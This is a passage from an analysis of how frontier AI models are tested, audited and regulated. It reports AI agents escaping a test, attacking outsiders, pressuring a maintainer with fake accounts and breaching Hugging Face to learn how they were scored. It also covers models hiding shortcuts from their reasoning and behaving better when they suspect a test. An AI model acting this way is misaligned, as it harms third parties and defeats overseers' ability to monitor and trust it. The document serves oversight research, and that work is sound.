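The Humanity's Last Exam questions were written to replace tests that had become too easy. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models had scored above 90% on popular older tests. Once most new models score that high, a test can barely distinguish them.

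METR had the same trouble with its time horizon. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so there were soon too few difficult ones to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, regulators could not have determined from this estimate whether the model exceeded it.

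METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the best public models could handle tasks that take a person up to 27 hours when the answers were easy to check. But if that limit keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will be able to handle even tasks eight times as long in about 11 months. Each of those tasks would take a person 216 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work, and METR would have to pay people to do them or guess how long they take.

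Harder tasks also tend to be harder to grade. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. A computer can check whether a program runs, but judging an argument or a choice of research direction takes an expert, and experts disagree. A law that limited AI's ability to conduct AI research would depend on judgments like these.

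### Models that recognize a test

Another weakness of behavioral tests is that the model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better in what appears to be a safety test, it will look safer than it is. It may also behave worse if it treats the scenario as fake and therefore harmless.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had an accident while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. It gave the model a hacking exercise on a practice network, with access to the real internet. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts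 to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises to see how common such behavior was. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 attempted one in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

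The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't say how much of the apparently large improvement came from better training and how much from recognizing the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

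The result for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs, its output correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful on the real internet, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

A regulator can't avoid the problem by asking a model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident and added more and more evidence that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, its answers increasingly described an attack as out of bounds and harmful to someone. When they let it continue the task, it went on attacking in every run, even with 16 pieces of evidence added. A test based only on the model's answers would have made it look much safer than it was.

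Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and the fourth case turned up later. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. AISI recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model said its surroundings were simulated. This seems right, since a model can mistake the real world for a test.

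Good behavior is harder to interpret. If a model behaves well in all of 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior in similar situations could still be about 3%. More runs would reduce this sampling error, but they would not help if the model recognized every run as a test.

### What happens when developers train against the measure

Testers now rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, which is how AISI learned what the models suspected. That evidence can lose its value if developers train models to make the reasoning look good. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated its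 improvement.

If regulators fined developers whenever a model's reasoning contained something alarming, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model not to write such things. A safer rule would require developers to preserve the reasoning and show it to testers, but would not make passing depend on the number of alarming passages.

### The dispute over a single number for capability

Some of these problems would matter less if one general measure could show how capable a model was. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

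For each token in a passage that the model has not seen before, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each correct one. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better prediction.

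According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior.

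Perplexity has advantages over most tests. It gives a precise number and doesn't reach a ceiling once models can answer every question. Evaluation awareness should matter less, since the score comes from raw predictions made before the model learns to act as an assistant. Perplexity also reflects improvements in efficiency that a compute threshold misses, as a METR employee pointed out in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

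Testing can also reveal sudden changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterward. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artifact.

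Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning and everything else that happens after pretraining. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

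Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, later estimated how much progress comes from other sources. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would move money and researchers into later training. Kaplan thinks progress through later training could be more dangerous.

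Loss figures also aren't comparable between companies, because each has measured loss on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.67. If training had to stop when loss per token fell below 0.70, only the second company would have to stop.

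Developers could correct for differences between tokenizers by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage. They would still need a shared text that no company had trained on, and a new one whenever the old one leaked. Nobody has a similar correction for the gains that come after pretraining. Perplexity would therefore work better as a trigger for closer examination, alongside a compute threshold, than as a limit by itself. It also doesn't measure safety, since two equally capable models could behave very differently toward a stranger's software project.

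### Do other industries have better tests?

Defenders of testing can point to dangers that tests have already found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's hacking incidents partly to its models' biased reasoning in favor of finishing a task and their willingness to do harm for a narrow goal. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Testing had evidently found the faults, but knowing about them did not prevent the incidents.

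Testers can also check for some of the things that can make a test misleading. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many instances of the model cheating. METR also asked OpenAI whether anything could have made the results misleading. METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

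Medicine and aviation use imperfect tests too. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after American regulators approved it, because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Before regulators will certify a jet engine, its maker has to fire birds into it while it is running. In 2009 geese heavier than the test birds stopped both engines of an airliner leaving New York, and the pilots had to land in the Hudson River. People did not conclude from either case that regulators should stop testing drugs or engines.

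Drug trials and bird-strike tests on jet engines are imperfect in ways that regulators understand. Drug officials can calculate how often a useless drug would appear to work by chance, and aviation officials know exactly how heavy the birds fired into the engine were. People who test frontier AI models often can't say how much their tests differ from real-world conditions. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which a jet engine does not.

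Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators kept their emissions limits and added road tests. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its behavior in real use. This is promising for models already on the market, but it can't help an agency that has to approve a model before its general release, unless the developer first releases it to a small group.

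### What would make a test fit for law

A legal test should measure something narrow enough for two laboratories to get the same answer. Suppose a law restricted any model that raised beginners' success at breaking into a practice network by more than 10 percentage points. Testers could give the model to 100 volunteers and have another 100 work without it. If 25% of the first group succeeded and 10% of the second, the difference would be 15 points, but with a margin of error of about 10 points, the true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to 10.4–19.6 points, just enough to show that the model was over the limit.

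A trial with 1,000 volunteers is expensive and slow and would cover only one danger, but it would be far better evidence than a multiple-choice exam. The rules would also have to specify the test conditions that change scores, including how long the model may reason, which tools it has, how many attempts count and whether its safeguards are on.

Lawmakers have to decide who bears the burden of proof when a test result is uncertain. With a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, Opus 4.6 would pass a 24-hour limit if officials had to prove it was over the limit, and fail if the developer had to prove it was under. Licensing laws normally put the burden on the developer. With tests this imprecise, that could block a harmless model for months, but putting the burden on officials could let a dangerous one through.

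To learn a test's error rate, researchers could build models with a known dangerous ability or a hidden tendency to misbehave, mix them with ordinary models, and count how many the testers catch. The testers shouldn't know which models are which. Researchers would have to repeat the exercise as developers built new kinds of model. Test questions also need replacing as models change. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that developers can't train on them, but secrecy won't stop the questions from becoming too easy for newer models. A statute should therefore name the danger and let an agency replace the test. Each test could perhaps have an expiry date that forces a review every six months.

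Current tests are good enough to support rules that attach consequences to bad results. If a model attacks outsiders during an exercise, a law can reasonably require the developer to investigate, strengthen its safeguards and test again. A good result deserves much less weight, particularly if the model identified the exercise as a possible test, and it shouldn't excuse the developer from monitoring the model after release.

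## Can outside auditors see enough to judge, and stay independent?

A developer that tests its own models has a reason to want good results. An outside auditor has less reason to want them, but depends on the developer for access to the model and records, and often for permission to publish. Auditors usually learn the most by working closely with a company, but working more closely also gives them more to lose by annoying it.

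Suppose a developer says that its safeguards stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and an auditor has to check. The two sides first agree on which model, safeguards and questions the audit will cover. The developer then gives the auditor access to the model, and perhaps to records and staff. The auditor tests the claim, for instance by trying hundreds of ways around the safeguards, and judges the results against a standard. Finally, someone decides how much of the report the public may read. A developer can weaken the audit at any of these steps, for example by leaving its most capable internal model out of the audit or removing the auditor's best evidence before publication.

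Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' own safety claims. Starting from a specific claim keeps the work manageable, but developers will presumably prefer claims they can defend, so auditors also need to be able to suggest claims of their own.

### What each level of access allows

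| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can do | What remains hard to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Ask questions, attempt jailbreaks, compare answers given to different groups | Whether a model behaves well or has recognized the test |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal information as well, such as the probability of each word | Judge how confident the model was and look for inconsistencies | What the rest of the model was computing |
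| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity | Retrain the model to stop refusing, search directly for weaknesses, look for internal signs of lying | How the company uses the model, and whether staff follow its procedures |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only a model's outputs will miss too much. With white-box access to the model's internals, including its weights, auditors can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. But even full access to the weights wouldn't show an auditor that a company had ignored its own warnings. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, documentation and the company's own test results.

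Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise long before then, while a company is using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded testing itself, but several of the summer's hacking incidents did happen during testing.

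### How much is more access worth?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors gain from each resource. They used small neural networks, called probes, as auditors. Each probe was trained on cases with known answers and then judged new ones. The researchers varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had (their measure of the auditor's compute).

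The first task was a fairness check. If a program approves 60% of one group of applicants and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 15 percentage points. The probes used 4 to 100 queries each to estimate this gap for small programs. For the larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 points, while more access to the program's internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

A fairness gap is a difference in a program's outputs between groups, so an auditor can estimate it without looking inside the program. If approval rates are near 50%, counting approvals among 50 people in each group gives a margin of error of about 20 points. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 2 points.

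The second task was to catch a developer who sometimes answered the auditor's query with the program's output for a different input. A lender, for example, could return a richer applicant's result when the auditor asked about a poor one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

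Probes that saw only the program's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw number behind each answer raised the average score by 0.08. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Full access made it possible to detect cheating, but not easy, since the average score was still only about 0.69. Probes with more data did better.

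The third task tested whether the probes could detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. These scores are averages and can be read the same way.

| Transcripts the probe learned from | No view of internal layers | One internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues describe an exchange rate between the resources. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor can accept less of one resource in return for more of another. For lie detection, 30 times as many transcripts didn't quite make up for losing access to one internal layer, except in one of the four models, Mistral. Further layers added almost nothing. For fairness checks, a developer could refuse to show a program's internals and offer more queries instead, and the auditor would lose little. An auditor checking for manipulated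 answers should refuse that offer if the queries return only yes or no.

These results support Casper and colleagues' position for audits of deception and manipulation, but not for every kind of audit. A law that required white-box access for a fairness check would expose trade secrets for little benefit.

These experiments differ greatly from an audit of a frontier model. The programs in the first two tasks had only five inputs. Compute meant the size of the probe, but auditors of a frontier model also need computing power to run the model itself. The charts show the best of 64 attempts at each combination, which overstates how well the probes would do in a real audit, because an auditor can't pick the best attempt by checking against the right answers.

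The lie detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which the model had instructions to deceive. They averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance on one kind. More data or access sometimes made them worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the training examples. An auditor looking for a new kind of deception is closer to the 0.67 case. White-box access is useful, but it doesn't yet give auditors a reliable way to detect lies.

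### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the exercises were impossible, and many of the AI agents given an impossible one looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored.

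OpenAI invited in three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who spent six days at its offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation of the breach, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report.

The investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, covering 26 June to 13 July. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the exercises had contributed to the behavior. The researchers were to establish what the agents did, why, and whether they hid it, but not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another. OpenAI said its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and had compromised more of the company's systems after 13 July, but the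 investigation covered neither. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would have needed answers to the excluded questions.

The investigators had unusually deep access in some ways. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't run the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had shut the model down and encrypted it. The investigators could also request data but not retrieve it themselves.

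OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this collection was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. To check the larger collection, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the collection for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other auditors could use this method, since a company trying to hide something would have to make two sets of records agree. The method offers less protection when the company supplies both sets, as OpenAI did here.

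Three people could not have read all this material. Assuming the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they would total 2.6 billion, and one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it produced over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. About 5% of the attackers had been copies of the same model, and METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis.

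OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. It also cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether important material was missing. They reported that the public version left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked an omission.

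METR took no fee, but it relies on good relationships with AI companies. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their substantive conclusions. Few auditors are so candid, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. It would still be better if developers could not choose whether to have an investigation.

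### Evaluators inside the companies

Much of the industry now favors embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others signed a letter setting out what they considered the least that such an arrangement needs. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Kevin Frazier, who has argued against state AI laws. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

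- Evaluators have editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and do no other significant business with the company. Their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
- Each company takes in several evaluation organizations with different expertise, and lets them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will survive a dispute.
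- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team such access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there were six evaluators and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

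OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Nobody can hold OpenAI to that promise, since it was voluntary.

### Who decides what the public reads

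Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But both companies privately sought considerable control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

The companies fear that evaluators will reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because one sentence about which training method worked could save a competitor months of experiments, and both companies have been seeking valuations above a trillion dollars. Anthropic also says some of its safety information could help malicious users.

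Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and stopping evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer might well prevent leaks, but an engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator about a neglected safety problem if a colleague is listening. The letter's signatories asked for private conversations, among other things.

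Trade secrets are especially hard to separate from evidence of danger. If a model improved suddenly because of a new training technique, the technique is valuable to rivals and may also be the best reason to expect further sudden improvements. METR ran into this problem in November when publishing its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

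METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to take METR's word for how it weighed that evidence, so an auditor's right to publish its conclusions isn't enough to let outsiders check them. The letter's signatories would let companies redact intellectual property, but only temporarily and through a restricted process.

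A regulator could read the auditor's full report under a duty of confidentiality, while the public read a shorter version. A second set of experts could then check the auditor's reasoning without revealing confidential details to competitors. Companies in other industries already show regulators confidential material, such as drug makers' manufacturing methods. The agency would need staff who could understand the report and security good enough to protect it from hackers.

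### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX in later accounts). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection. Each company should

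- control and monitor its models during training and use;
- have an internal team check that those controls work;
- have an external auditor or evaluator assess them as well; and
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The structure resembles financial oversight, in which internal and external auditors also report to a board committee. But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

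The accord set no deadlines, but the companies and the White House's SI Force agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

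A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The company also sets the standards for its own controls, and the auditor will start work up to a month before the company has settled them. One company could hire a large team with full access to its training runs while another hired a small firm to review its paperwork, and both could say they had an external auditor.

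The accord may still be useful because it gives companies a reason to start hiring auditors now, so that auditors have some experience before Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings in their decisions. The four layers at least ensure that the findings are reported to directors, who can act on them.

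### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Public companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them, and the accountants have sometimes protected the client instead of investors. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. An auditor in that position could lose much more than the audit fee by objecting to the accounts.

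After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and required the lead audit partner to change every five years. It also barred an audit firm from auditing a company for a year after a member of the firm's audit team became a top financial executive there. These rules removed some of the worst conflicts of interest, though companies still paid their own auditors.

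The most direct evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because a model's goals are much harder to measure than a chimney's smoke.

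AI evaluators often need fees less than accountants do. METR, for example, takes no payment from companies for its assessments. But *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that many safety research organizations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use free credits from AI companies and take money from donors concerned about human extinction. Skeptics told Olson that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

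Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's written independence standard, AEF-1, has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could in principle receive a job offer from a developer while evaluating it. The standard also allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

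These are good reasons to tighten the standard, but they don't show that any particular evaluation was biased. Bak-Coleman also thinks predictions that AI will destroy humanity are crankish, and so disagrees with many of these evaluators about more than their finances. The forum could close most of the gaps by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and wait a year before joining a company they had evaluated, and by requiring donors to declare their shares.

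The standard can't do much about future access, which Bak-Coleman also identifies as a source of pressure. Any evaluator that depends on invitations has to worry that a critical report could end its access. The law requires public companies to be audited, so they can't respond to a bad audit by giving up audits. A similar law would give AI auditors much more security, though a developer free to choose its auditor could still replace a strict one with a lenient one. A regulator could prevent that by assigning auditors or by requiring a good reason for dismissing one.

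### A small pool of people

Assigning auditors works only if there are enough of them. If each of the six companies in the accord took in three six-person evaluation teams, the size of METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need 108 people in total. That isn't many by the standards of accounting, but each person would need to understand frontier models and be willing to forgo a job building them. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If companies insist that nobody evaluate two of them at once, evaluation organizations will need a separate team for each company.

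Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them. A ban on anyone with past ties might leave only auditors who don't know what to look for. A waiting period of a year or two seems a better compromise, along with a rule that auditors can't evaluate companies in which they own shares.

Large consulting firms have more staff, but also more clients. Accenture announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which is probably the kind of significant commercial relationship that the letter's signatories want evaluators to avoid. Some people with Washington connections have told Axios they are considering starting their own evaluation firms. These firms might be more independent of the industry, but would have to recruit from the same small pool.

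Some audits don't need specialists who can interpret a model's internal activity. If the pattern Goyal and colleagues found for simple programs holds for larger ones, university researchers with ordinary access and enough queries could check frontier models for unfair treatment of different groups. The specialists could then work inside the companies, looking for deception and manipulated evidence.

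## Can regulators act on what they find?

An auditor can report that a developer has broken the law, but only a government can fine the company or order its model off the market. Officials need enough staff to understand the report, legal authority over what happened, and a penalty severe enough to deter the company.

### Four months of European enforcement

The EU has the broadest powers of any regulator of frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September, a European Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

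The unit that uses these powers has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By comparison, METR's team at Anthropic alone has six.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

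OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office documents about the summer's hacking incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission asked for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

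On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

So far, the office has only asked the two companies questions, and they have replied. That isn't a bad start for an agency that has had its powers for four months, but someone has to check the answers. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories warn that the heaviest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, and to use its full range of sanctions if the replies are inadequate.

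### The American testing center

The US government's testing center, CAISI, has no power to fine anyone. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for 20 specialists and leave nothing for computing. The outside investigation of OpenAI's breach used about $400,000 in free computing credits, equal to 4% of the center's annual budget.

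The center has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now acting director. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

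Critics worry that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders can't check while the center publishes nothing. This would matter more if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, which would give the center power over what developers may build. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the center to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time.

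Funding is the easier problem. A levy of 0.1% on the revenue of one company with $50 billion in annual sales would raise $50 million, five times the center's current budget.

### California and New York

In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes, but a separate body, the state's Attorney General, can seek penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

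The public can see very little of how California handles AI incident reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The emergency office will publish only a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Secrecy is sensible for details that would help a hacker, but it can also hide an office's failure to act on the reports. Without revealing trade secrets, the state could publish how many reports it received, how long officials took to respond and how many cases went to the Attorney General.

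New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to enforce it. The department is used to supervising large companies that are reluctant to disclose information, but it will have to hire people who understand AI models.

### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face breach

Good enforcers can't act on an event that the law doesn't cover. California's SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because it requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

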